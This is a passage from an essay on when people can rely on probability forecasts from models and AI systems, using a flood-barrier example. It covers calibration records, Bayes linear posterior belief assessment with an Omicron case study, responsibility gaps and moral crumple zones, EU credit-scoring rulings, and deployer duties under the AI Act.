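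Alignment could also help users learn from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a user must lose, with and without alignment, while she learns when to trust a system. If she has three levels of confidence and the system has twenty, there are 60 combinations. Without alignment, in the worst case, she has to learn the right decision for each one separately, and her total loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the product of the number of combinations and the number of decisions. With perfect alignment, she only needs to find one cut-off for each of her own three levels, and the growth in her loss no longer depends on how many levels of confidence the system has.

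### When the record stops applying

These results on learning assume that the user finds out afterwards what would have happened either way. If the official raises the barrier whenever the model gives 0.3, the town never floods on those nights, and a record of actual floods would make every warning look like a false alarm. She has to record instead whether the water rose high enough to flood an unprotected quay.

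The record also has to be long enough. Suppose the model has forecast a 0.3 probability of flooding ten times, and three floods followed. The model looks calibrated, but if the true frequency were 15%, low enough that raising the barrier would waste money, three or more floods in ten would still happen 18% of the time. Thirty floods in 100 nights with that forecast would be much better evidence, since even a true frequency of 20% would produce that many only about 1% of the time. Rare disasters need far longer records. If a hospital would evacuate at any probability above 0.001, it would need about 3,000 tides without a disaster to rule out a true frequency of 0.001 by the usual 5% standard. Perhaps no single town has a record that long for the conditions its residents fear most.

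Selective testing makes a short record even less reliable. If a company tried 20 models, each on a different set of ten nights, and the true frequency of floods was 15% for all of them, the chance that at least one model's record would show three or more floods would be 98%. The company could publish only that record, and everything in it would be true. The official should ask how many models the company tried, and whether it picked this one before or after seeing the results.

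A forecast may also change the event. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that someone who sees each forecast and controls what happens next can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A tide forecast doesn't affect the tide, but fraudsters can learn which transactions a bank's model classifies as safe. The model's good record may then start to worsen as soon as people rely on it.

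Even a long and honest track record covers only the past. Draper (2006) observes in *Coherence and calibration* that anyone can check whether a method was calibrated on past data, but expecting it to stay calibrated requires a judgement about how the future resembles the past. In 1992, a Scottish trial with 311 patients found that a clot-dissolving drug cut deaths after heart attacks by 49%. The statisticians Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter doubted the result because chemically similar drugs had reduced deaths much less, and they predicted a reduction of about 27% for the whole class. A review in 2000 put the reduction at about 17%. Their prediction was still too high, but knowing about the other drugs brought them much closer than the trial's result alone would have.

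Philosophers raise a related difficulty for reliabilism called the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. The process behind any one forecast belongs to many types, which may differ in reliability. Tonight's figure comes from the latest version of this centre's model and is for an estuary during an October gale. The centre might do well overall but badly on estuaries in gales. A reliabilist has to say which type counts, much as a forecaster has to choose a reference class, and the record alone can't settle this. An official who knows that gales push water up estuaries has some idea which part of the record to check. She therefore needs some understanding of floods, even if she understands little about the software.

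Lange's first reason for not deferring to a system is that a question falls outside the domain in which people have tested it. Applying this reason depends on the same kind of judgement. So does applying Dixon's proposal that a language model's estimates should guide action only within the scope that tests have validated, and that outside this scope the model should abstain or ask for human review.

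A good track record in one use of an estimate may not justify relying on it for another. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. If a reviewer uses the assistant's confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, the scores only have to be lower for the doubtful answers. If the system sends out every answer above some cut-off without review, a score at the cut-off has to mean the same thing from one day to the next. Likewise, a flood model's record of always ranking the most dangerous nights first doesn't show that 0.2 is the right threshold for raising the barrier.

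### Whether showing confidence helps people decide

A reliable figure is useful only if people respond to it well. They may misread it, or understand it and still gain nothing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that the AI found hard were hard for them too. An official who is told that the model is unsure needs other evidence, such as the soil. People already seem inclined to rely on track records. In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, which the paper also reviews, the accuracy that people observed for themselves had more effect than the AI's stated confidence on whether they accepted its answers.

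In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. The theorems are about users who treat the figures as true, so this doesn't contradict them. If people give an AI's advice too little weight, for example, exaggerated confidence could push them closer to the right decision.

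Poelitz and colleagues ran an experiment with 210 people, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a human told an AI which piece to place. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. Those who saw only the AI's usual message, and not the board, accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling correct placements from wrong ones. For another group, the researchers added to the message a precise description of the chosen piece and, whenever the AI was wrong, an expression of doubt. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

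The researchers could place the doubts so well because they knew the answers. In a more realistic version, they placed doubts where the AI's own probabilities were most spread out, which picked out errors only slightly better than chance. Participants also responded to these doubts, but their decisions didn't improve. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed doubts can do more harm than good.

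Their tests of three language models, including GPT-5.5, suggest why the AI's doubts were so poorly placed. The models reported more uncertainty when the instructions were vague, but hardly any more when several pieces looked alike, even though similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. A partner who could see the similar pieces would have information that the AI's confidence didn't reflect, as the official does when she checks the soil. The models also seldom asked for help. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

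### What a forecasting record licenses

AI systems now have substantial public records in forecasting contests. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026, and the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions, comparing AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

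This is good evidence for the reply that a record can stand in for understanding. Someone who would act on the professionals' forecasts has nearly as much reason to act on the bot team's forecasts for questions of the same kind, even if she doesn't know how the bots work. But someone who relied on the 2025 record would now badly underrate the bots, so an old record can lead people to trust a forecaster too little as well as too much.

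But that record belongs to a team of the ten best bots, so a user who consults a single bot can't rely on it. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The scores are also relative and averaged over many questions. They show that the ten-bot team did about as well as the professionals, but not whether 30% of the events to which it gave a probability of 0.3 happened. Our official would need to know that before applying her threshold.

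Whether users can rely on a track record also depends on the kind of question. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and that researchers need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. An example is the conditional question of how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

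The official's question about tonight's tide is traditional. She could build a track record for a bot at her own quay by writing down its figure before each high tide for a few months and comparing the figures with the water levels. A council deciding whether to dredge the channel has a conditional question. It needs to know how likely floods would be with and without dredging, but it will see only what happens under the option it chooses.

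## Endorsing a few statements from a complex system

A council deciding whether to dredge can't check a model's record on that question, so it has to rely on somebody's judgement about how far to trust the model. Nobody could vouch for everything the model outputs. Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, propose that modellers form their own estimates of the few quantities that matter for a decision and treat the model's outputs as evidence about them.

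### Why nobody believes the whole model

Suppose a flood model covers nine quays, each of which will either flood or stay dry on each of the next seven nights. The model assigns a probability to each of the 2^63 possible combinations, or about nine quintillion. Our official needs only the probability that her own quay will flood tonight. A modeller who endorsed the whole model would also be vouching for probabilities she doesn't need, such as the chance that the third and eighth quays flood on Tuesday and none do on Wednesday.

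Modellers can rarely justify believing all of a model's probabilities by believing the few dozen choices that imply them, and Williamson and Goldstein use their own work to show why. They combined a simulator of the world's oceans with temperature measurements at four depths to estimate the average temperature at about 1,400 metres. They treated the simulator's errors as independent of its output, which implies an ocean that breaks the laws of fluid motion. They described the simulator as equally smooth across all its settings, largely because this made the calculations easier. For one parameter, they picked a standard distribution when another would have done just as well. These are sensible ways to get an answer, but no ocean scientist believes them, so none has reason to believe every probability they imply.

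Their solution starts from de Finetti's view that expectation is more basic than probability. Your expectation of a quantity is the number you would choose if your penalty were the square of your error. Let the quantity be 1 if the quay floods and 0 if it doesn't. If the official is 30% confident of a flood, choosing 0.3 gives her an expected penalty of 0.21, and any other choice gives a higher one (0.5 gives 0.25). Her probability of a flood is therefore one of her expectations, and she can commit to it without committing to a probability for anything else.

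### The update

Suppose a forecaster has to tell the council how many homes a coming storm will flood. A complex system will produce a figure, but before looking at it she writes down five judgements. She expects 400 flooded homes, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of her error) of 200. She expects the system's figure to be 400 as well, with a standard deviation of 170. She puts the correlation between the system's figure and the true number at 0.8, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

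Write *X* for the true number and *Z* for the system's output. Her new estimate is

E(*X*) + [Cov(*X*, *Z*) / Var(*Z*)] × (*Z* − E(*Z*)).

The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Z*), is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the variance, Var(*Z*), is the square of the output's standard deviation. The fraction is therefore 0.8 × 200 / 170, or about 0.94. If the system's output is 900, which is 500 more than she expected, she raises her estimate by 0.94 × 500, to about 871. Her new variance is the old one multiplied by 1 minus the square of the correlation, so her standard deviation falls from 200 to 120.

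She never has to believe the 900. She does have to believe her five judgements, and each of them can change the answer.

| Her judgements | New estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 871 | 120 |
| She expects an output of 500, because the system tends to run high | 776 | 120 |
| She thinks the correlation is only 0.5 | 694 | 173 |
| She expects the output to vary more, with a standard deviation of 250 | 720 | 120 |

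These differences matter if the council would open a second shelter for more than 800 homes. But people can argue about them. A colleague who thinks the system's estimates are too high can give examples, which is much easier than disputing nine quintillion probabilities.

The forecaster can justify raising the barrier by endorsing even less. Suppose he starts from the town's base rate of 0.1, expects the model to give 0.1 on average, and sees it give 0.3. His new probability is 0.1 plus the fraction times the 0.2 difference, which exceeds the official's threshold of 0.2 if the fraction is above one half. If he thinks the model is calibrated, the fraction is 1 and he ends up at 0.3. If he has doubts, he might choose 0.6 and end up at 0.22. He has to defend only the claim that the model's figure should move him more than halfway from 0.1 to 0.3.

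Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, point out that this shortcut gives the same estimate as a full Bayesian analysis for a wide family of standard models, including many for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. For example, the modeller whose prior was equivalent to two floods in twenty tides, and who then saw three in ten, gets 0.17 from both Bayes' theorem and this formula.

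With several systems, the modeller also has to judge how their outputs are related, to avoid counting near-copies twice. Each system may have endless versions that differ in settings nobody has strong views about. Williamson and Goldstein therefore sort the versions into classes. Within a class, the modeller has no reason to expect one version's answer to differ from another's in any particular direction, so a few runs can represent the rest.

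### Other ways to use imperfect models

A more familiar precaution is sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary their assumptions and report whether the result changes. It can expose a problem, but it includes no rule for what to believe afterwards.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. Suppose two flood models start with equal weights, and every winter's data are twice as probable under the first as under the second. After ten winters the odds favour the first by 1,024 to 1, and the second has almost no effect on the average. This weighting is right if one of the models is true, but even if both are wrong, the average ends up depending on whichever is closer to the truth. Williamson and Goldstein reject the method for problems like theirs because they already know that none of their models is true.

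Stacking combines forecasts from several models, using the weights that would have best predicted past data, and doesn't require any of the models to be true. Scientists advising the British government combined Covid forecasts this way in 2020. Somebody still has to choose how to measure predictive success. Stacking also produces a complete probability distribution, which still includes all the statements that nobody was willing to endorse.

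Bayes' theorem is equivalent to finding the distribution that best balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. Generalised Bayesian inference changes the theorem by letting the modeller choose a different measure of fit, for example one that gives less influence to outliers. Bird and colleagues object that choosing such a measure is at least as hard as stating probabilities.

*Post-Bayesian Beliefs* (Knoblauch, 2026) also explains that, with enough data, ordinary Bayesian methods and many generalised ones put almost all their probability on a single setting of the model, even when no setting is right. For example, if peak water levels cluster around 2 metres on calm nights and 3 metres in gales, and both are equally common, a model that allows only one typical level will eventually settle on 2.5 metres, which almost never occurs. Knoblauch and colleagues proposed an alternative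 in 2025 that scores the combined prediction of many settings instead of scoring each separately, so it could keep both 2 and 3 metres.

A stacked or generalised model may well produce better forecasts, but its distribution still isn't anybody's judgement, and the official wants something that a person will defend. A modeller can also use the model's output as one of the figures in a posterior belief assessment.

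### Omicron cases in nine regions

Bird and colleagues applied the method to a real problem. In December 2021, a team of statisticians at the University of Exeter was estimating the spread of Omicron, then a new variant of the Covid virus, for a group that reported to the British government's scientific advisers. The team sent in the results of its models separately and left others to combine them. The study reconstructs what the team's leader could have reported instead: a personal estimate of the number of Omicron cases in each of England's nine regions on 8 December. (Williamson, one of the study's authors, belonged to the team.)

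Laboratories could spot probable Omicron cases because a common test failed to detect one of the virus's genes. The *Omicron SGTF case update* (2021) reported 705 such cases in England in the week from 30 November, mostly in London and the South East, and officials believed that cases could be doubling every two and a half to three days. The modeller expected 400 such cases in London on 8 December, but thought this could be wrong by a couple of days' growth. They treated a doubling to 800 as two standard deviations above the forecast, so the standard deviation was 200.

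The researchers asked hypothetical questions to find out how the regions were related. For example, they asked how many cases the modeller would expect in the South East if London turned out to have 500. The modeller said 200, up from 180. A series of such questions produced correlations between all nine regions.

The modeller then sorted the team's four models into three classes, and judged how closely each class would track the truth in each region.

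| Class | Models | Correlation with true cases, London | South West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple growth curve for each region | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Two models that divide England into 6,856 areas and link neighbouring ones | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | A more flexible model that uses 33,755 smaller areas | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The modeller gave reasons for these numbers. The models in classes 2 and 3 estimate each area partly from data on the areas around it, which helps in London. The South West has a long coast and borders Wales, for which the models had no data, so the modeller expected them to do worse than a simple curve in the South West.

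After the modeller saw the outputs, their estimates of the typical London result for the three classes were about 966, 1,013 and 1,067. Their estimate of the true number of cases was 1,125, which is higher than any weighted average of the three could be. The modeller had judged that the models' results would vary less than the true number, so results far above 400 suggested that the true number was even further above it. In the calculation, the amounts by which the three classes exceeded 400 have weights of about 0.20, 0.49 and 0.47, which add up to more than 1 and raise the estimate by 725.

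The outputs resolved 79.7% of the modeller's initial variance for London, reducing the standard deviation from 200 to about 90. Further runs could have raised this to at most 83.7%, because the modeller had set aside the rest for things that all the models missed. Even unlimited computing would have reduced the standard deviation only from 90 to about 81. In the South West, unlimited runs would have resolved just 60.7% of the variance, so an adviser who needed a better figure there would have known to look for a different kind of evidence.

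In the North West the assessment was 371, again above every model's output, because the modeller believed the region had closer links to London than the models captured. Someone in Manchester who knew the travel figures could have challenged that belief, but not if the team had sent only its models' outputs, which didn't include it.

The formula can produce a range that includes negative counts, as it did for the North East. The assessment there was 9 cases with a standard deviation of about 12, so a range of two standard deviations either side runs from −16 to 34. Bird and colleagues cut the range off at zero when they drew it. Astfalck and colleagues have since developed a version of the update that allows only possible values, so an estimated count can't be negative.

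### What the guarantee covers

Bird and colleagues prove that the assessment is at least as close to the truth as the output of any single system the modeller consulted. The formula gives the best estimate that can be made by multiplying the outputs by fixed weights and adding a constant. Any one system's output is itself an estimate of this kind, so it can't be closer to the truth than the assessment.

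But "close" here means close in the modeller's own expectation. The forecaster with the flooded homes expects a squared error of 14,400 from her own assessment and 14,500 from copying the system, so she expects to gain almost nothing in accuracy by using her own. If she thinks the system runs 100 homes too high, the error she expects from copying it rises to 24,500, and she expects her correction to improve accuracy a lot. Yet if she is wrong about that and her other judgements are right, her corrected estimate has an expected squared error of about 23,300, and she would have done better to copy the system. The theorem holds either way, so it gives the council no reason to prefer her estimate unless they have reason to trust her judgements.

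The second part of the proof shows that the assessment is also at least as close as any single output to what the modeller will believe once all the results are in. This requires some link between a person's beliefs at different times. Goldstein, in *Temporal coherence*, observes that Doctor Jekyll has no obvious reason to respect the opinions he will hold as Mister Hyde. He proposes a modest link, that if you are sure you won't prefer B to A tomorrow, you shouldn't prefer B to A today. Goldstein calls this "not a rationality requirement" but a weak principle that will often seem reasonable. An official could therefore reject it without being irrational, though she seems to have little reason to do so when the subject is tides.

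A more practical problem is that the new variance doesn't depend on the system's output. The forecaster's standard deviation falls to 120 whether the system gives 400, exactly as she expected, or 900, which is almost three standard deviations away. A surprise that large might reasonably make her doubt her original judgements. Suppose her beliefs had followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme results more likely, with the same averages, standard deviations and correlation. Bayes' theorem would then give the same estimate of 871, but with a standard deviation of about 205, so she would be slightly less certain than before she saw the output. Goldstein describes the adjusted variance as an upper limit on the variance a person should expect to end up with. That expectation is an average over all possible outputs, so the adjusted variance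 can be far too small for a surprising one.

For London, the Omicron estimates for all three classes were at least three and a half standard deviations above what the modeller had expected. Bird and colleagues say the update corrected the modeller's initial underestimate, and it did move the estimate a long way. But the modeller would have reported the same standard deviation, 90, if every model had given 400. After being so wrong about the size of the outbreak, the modeller had grounds to be less sure of the correlations too, and an adviser should probably have read the range of 945 to 1,305 as too narrow.

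The modeller also supplied these judgements from memory in 2023, after knowing for more than a year how the wave turned out. The researchers claim that one advantage of the method is that people commit to their views before they see the models' outputs, and so can't adjust them to match. The prior of 400 doesn't look like it was chosen to seem accurate in hindsight, but hindsight could have affected the correlations without anyone noticing.

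The study was an illustration, so it doesn't test whether 1,125 was accurate. Official figures don't easily settle this, because the *Omicron daily overview* (2021) for 14 December gives London a running total of 5,990 suspected cases but no separate count for the 8th. It isn't clear that the models were all estimating the same thing, because two modelled only cases in which a laboratory had found the gene missing, while the other two also allowed for cases in which no laboratory had checked for the gene.

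Even a careful modeller may find the judgements hard to make. For the Omicron study, the modeller had to state 54 correlations involving the three classes, six for each region, and it would be difficult to defend choosing 0.65 over 0.70. The researchers filled in hundreds more by making assumptions. For example, they assumed that one class's result for the South East was informative about another class's result for London only through what it implied about the first class's own London result.

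Williamson and Goldstein suggest simulation as an alternative. The modeller invents a plausible truth, generates artificial measurements from it, runs every analysis on them and records how the answers relate to the invented truth. For the ocean they did this 13,000 times with 72 analyses each, which took a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores. The assessment came to 2.921°C, compared with 2.951°C from their original analysis, with at least 14% less uncertainty. But they had no ocean expert to consult, so they drew the invented truths from the same models they had declined to believe. They call the example illustrative and say they would rather ask an expert for a real decision. One class of models also received a weight of −0.84, so a higher temperature from those models would have lowered the estimate. Negative weights can make mathematical sense when models overlap, but an official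 would struggle to explain one to the town.

Experience could improve the judgements. During the pandemic the team reported every week, and Bird and colleagues suggest that modellers could learn the weights by comparing each week's estimate with what happened. The forecaster of flooded homes could do the same after each storm. Until she has, the council is relying on her judgement. It cannot endorse the whole model, but it can decide whether to trust a person who has stated her reasons. If that trust has some basis, it meets J. Q. Smith's standard of "you or an expert you trust".

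### Could it work for general-purpose AI?

Bird and colleagues extended the method to systems that give an estimate without a measure of uncertainty, as most neural networks do. The mathematics allows the system to be a language model. The person making the assessment doesn't need to have built the system, because the formula uses only her beliefs about its outputs. A hydrologist who works for the town could assess a language model's answers about the quay.

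Suppose the official starts with a flood probability of 0.1 and expects the language model's answers to average 0.1. She treats each answer as the sum of two parts. The first is the same however she words the question, and has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.2 with whether the quay floods. The second varies randomly with the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If she asks once and gets 0.3, her probability rises only to about 0.14, because the high answer could easily be due to the wording. If she asks in twenty different ways and the answers average 0.3, it rises to about 0.21, and she should raise the barrier. Even if she asked in unlimited ways and got the same average, it would rise only to 0.22, because repetition can't correct an error that every answer shares, such as failing to account for last week's dredging.

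The hydrologist can measure the variation between wordings in an afternoon, but the correlation of 0.2 is much harder to justify. The Exeter modeller knew how the models treated coastlines, and so could give reasons for trusting some of them less in the South West. Few people could say anything comparable about how a language model handles estuaries. The hydrologist would have to compare its past answers with past floods, as she would to work out a likelihood ratio. The formula would then be a convenient way to use that track record, but wouldn't replace it.

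The number of questions is another obstacle. A town with one barrier asks the same question before every tide, so an afternoon spent on five judgements is soon worth the effort. Doctors in a hospital might ask a language model hundreds of different questions in a day, and nobody could make separate judgements about each. The hospital could group similar questions, such as those about whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and have a specialist assess the system's answers for the whole group. That would help with common, important questions, but not with the unusual ones that people often bring to a general-purpose system.

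The method also needs a quantity whose true value someone could in principle find out. *Beyond Quantification* gives the example of a mathematician judging whether someone has grasped a concept or only learned a procedure. A lecturer could combine her own expectation of a student's mark on an unfamiliar problem with a language model's prediction, but she would still have to decide how much the mark reveals about the student's understanding.

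## What responsibility requires of those who act

A forecaster who signs an estimate and a council that acts on it may both have to answer for the outcome. Suppose the official sees a forecast that gives a 0.1 probability of flooding and leaves the barrier down, and the quay floods that night at a cost of 100. When people in the town ask who was responsible, they could mean several things.

The official helped cause the damage, since the quay would have stayed dry if she had raised the barrier, but she doesn't necessarily deserve blame. If the forecast was calibrated, paying 20 to avert an expected loss of 10 would have been a poor use of the town's money. Either way, she is accountable to the council, so she has to explain what she did and why, as she would even if there had been no flood. Whether anyone is liable, and so has to pay compensation, depends on the law. A court might make the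 council pay even if nobody there did anything wrong.

Any of these can occur without the others. If she ignores a forecast of 0.3 because she wants to get home early, and the water stays low, she deserves blame but has caused no damage. Bird and colleagues point out that a modeller may not be liable when software sold by their company goes wrong, but the company may still ask them to help fix it. They think modellers can't avoid some accountability in this ethical sense, because modellers understand the system and its limits better than anyone else.

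### Whether anyone is to blame

Philosophers since Aristotle have commonly held that a person is to blame for an act only if she knew what she was doing, or could have found out, and had enough control to do something else. Ignorance doesn't always excuse her, because it can be her own fault. An official who missed the 0.3 because she never opened the bulletin is to blame for not opening it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Suppose the flood model retrains itself every week on new gauge readings. One night it gives 0.02, so the official leaves the barrier down, and the quay floods. The programmers never chose the rule that produced 0.02 and couldn't have predicted it, and the official could neither inspect the rule nor change it. By Matthias's argument, nobody had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.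 He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and doubted that traditional ideas of responsibility could close the gap.

But the programmers didn't need to predict that figure to know that a self-retraining model will sometimes go wrong. They chose to release it, and they could have limited how far one update could move its figures or tested every update on past floods before the town relied on it. Similarly, a dog owner who leaves the gate open can be at fault without foreseeing which passer-by the dog will bite. Much of the gap disappears if we ask about the decisions to build, buy and switch on the system.

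Some of the responsibility gap may remain. If the programmers tested every update, the council checked the model's record, and the model then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame for a freak wave. A defender of Matthias could answer that a freak wave involves no decision, and that people whose homes flooded because of a decision reasonably want someone to answer for it. But someone can answer for a decision without being to blame for the flooding.

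Bird and colleagues hold roughly this view. They think the case for excusing modellers assumes that nobody can be responsible for a system they don't understand or whose results they can't anticipate. By that standard, nobody could be responsible for any technical innovation. They instead ask modellers to be as open as possible about how they influenced a system and about what remains uncertain when other people use it. This is a good reply about accountability, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for the 0.02, so one could accept it and still agree with Matthias about blame.

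A similar gap in responsibility can arise without machine learning. If ten teams each leave a small error in the flood model and the errors add up, every team may have done acceptable work, and investigators looking for a careless individual won't find one. They should ask who had the job of checking the whole model. If nobody had it, the centre's managers have to explain why.

### Blame without control

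Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator nearest an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while an indicator light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the valve a command to close. The operators thought it showed the valve's actual position, and the panel's designers had made that mistake likely, so "operator error" is an incomplete description of what followed.

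Suppose our town buys a system that operates the barrier automatically, and keeps the official on duty to stop it when it goes wrong. She sees only its final recommendation and has one minute to object. Over several years the system makes 20 serious errors, and she could have caught only one of them. If the town holds her responsible for every error she fails to stop, it will blame her for 19 she had no way to catch, and it may never ask the manufacturer about any of them.

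Kirsten Martin, who studies business ethics, proposed a principle in 2019 that would protect the user. A company that develops an algorithm also decides how large a part people can play in the decisions it informs. If the design prevents users from taking responsibility, Martin argues, the company should be accountable for the results. Bird and colleagues cite Martin for the view that developers of "inscrutable" systems should bear more accountability than other developers. Otherwise, a company could reduce its accountability by making its product harder to understand.

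The case for penalising opacity is persuasive where the company chose to be obscure, for instance by keeping secret which readings its flood model uses. It is weaker where the opaque model is more accurate. If an opaque model costs the town 300 over forty tides and the best transparent one costs 350, penalising opacity as such could leave the town with the worse model. But the opaque model's developer could reasonably owe the town something else, such as test results from similar quays and a list of the conditions in which the model has failed.

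Bird and colleagues write mostly about modellers, but their account seems to make users answerable too. They hold that anyone who acts on a modeller's uncertainty adopts it, and that the modeller should explain it well enough for users to decide whether to adopt it. Someone who has that choice can fairly be asked to defend it. The forecaster who expected 400 flooded homes would then answer for her five judgements, including how closely the system's figure tracks the truth. The council would answer for relying on her and for setting 800 homes as the threshold for opening a second shelter.

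Holding either the forecaster or the official more responsible needn't make the other less so. If the forecaster invented tonight's figure and the official knew it, both deserve full blame. Compensation is different because the total is fixed. If a court awards 100 and collects 70 from the centre, it can collect only 30 from the council. Blame isn't divided this way, so the official can't use Martin's principle as an excuse. It relieves her only of what she had no means of doing, even though it makes the developer answerable for more.

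### Satisfying an auditor

In Rougier and Crucifix's simple model, the official is a risk manager who acts for stakeholders, here the townspeople. They pay her and fund whatever she decides to do, and they appoint an auditor whom she has to satisfy. The auditor looks at how she selected her expert and obtained the expert's judgement. She can document both, but no document could show that 0.3 was the right figure for one particular tide.

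Before the flood season, she could write down which quay and conditions the forecasts cover, who is responsible for them, and how they have performed at her quay. She could add the costs that give her a threshold of 0.2 and when she would depart from the forecast. On the night, she would record the forecast probability, the time, anything she knew that the forecasters didn't, and her decision. She could do all this without knowing the equations for the tide. "I followed the model" would be a reasonable answer to the auditor only if she had this file to support it.

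The file depends on what other people keep. Xia and colleagues distinguish the person or system whose uncertainty a signal expresses from whoever acts on it, and treat lasting records, such as audit trails, as a separate place where the signal has to appear. Suppose the centre's software converts the duty forecaster's 0.3 into an amber light and saves only the word "amber". The official could still make a good decision that night, but an auditor couldn't tell afterwards whether the figure had been 0.21 or 0.45, or whether it came from a forecaster or straight from the simulator. Xia and colleagues observe that good calibration isn't enough for such a record, which must also show what the figure covered and where it came from.

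The auditor has to judge her by what she knew at the time. In the example of forty high tides, her policy cost the town less than always raising the barrier or never raising it would have. She still raised it on seven nights that stayed dry and left it down on one that flooded, and an auditor who judged only by outcomes would count those eight nights as mistakes that cost the town 240.

An unfair audit would also change what she does. If she could lose her job over a missed flood but faces no penalty for a needless closure, she has a personal reason to raise the barrier every night. The town would then pay 800 over the forty tides instead of 300.

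### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

European courts have had to decide who makes a decision when one company supplies a probability and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to make future payments. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

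According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the disputed question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was whether a credit score could be a decision, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough. The referring German court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and refused credit in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies on it that heavily. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected SCHUFA's view that only the lenders' independent decisions affected applicants.

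The Court wanted to prevent a gap similar to the one that worried Matthias. If the lender alone counted as making the decision, an applicant would have to ask the lender to explain it, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. The agency knows, but would have no duty to explain it.

One odd consequence is that the modeller's legal position depends on the user's habits. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. Of every 100 applicants with a poor score, one bank refuses 97, while the other looks at savings and income and refuses 55. The agency has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the second's, though it did the same work for both. The first bank treats the score much as Zagzebski would have us treat an authority, by letting it replace other reasons. Doing so brings the agency within the rules on automated decisions,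 but doesn't excuse the bank for choosing to rely on the agency. (The ruling didn't end the dispute. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) notes that the German court still had to examine whether national law contained a suitable exception.)

A second case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit*, 2025). According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company has to describe the "procedure and principles"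 so that she can tell which of her personal data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court didn't think handing over a complicated formula would be enough. A company might do better to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with two fewer missed payments. Our official could likewise tell the townspeople that she would have left the barrier down if the forecast had been below 0.2.

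Such an explanation helps a person challenge a mistake in her own data, but it doesn't show her whether the score is accurate. Suppose an agency gives everyone with two missed payments a 40% chance of default, and only 10% of them default. A customer could understand why she got 40% without knowing it was four times too high. An auditor would also want to see the agency's track record.

### Duties on organisations that use AI

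The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties directly on organisations that use AI systems, known as deployers. Its *Article 26* requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and report the problem. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

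The listed duties don't require a deployer to know how the system reaches its figures, or to believe them. They are closer to Lange's conditions for deference, since they are meant to enable someone to notice when deference to the system is no longer justified. An official who could spot a bad forecast but had no authority to overrule it would be a crumple zone, and Article 26 would require her employer to give her that authority.

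Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. For a flood model, six months covers about 350 high tides, enough to learn something about its calibration. But a bank that deleted its logs after six months would have nothing to compare with most of the defaults on five-year loans. It would need to keep the logs much longer to know whether the scores it bought were any good.

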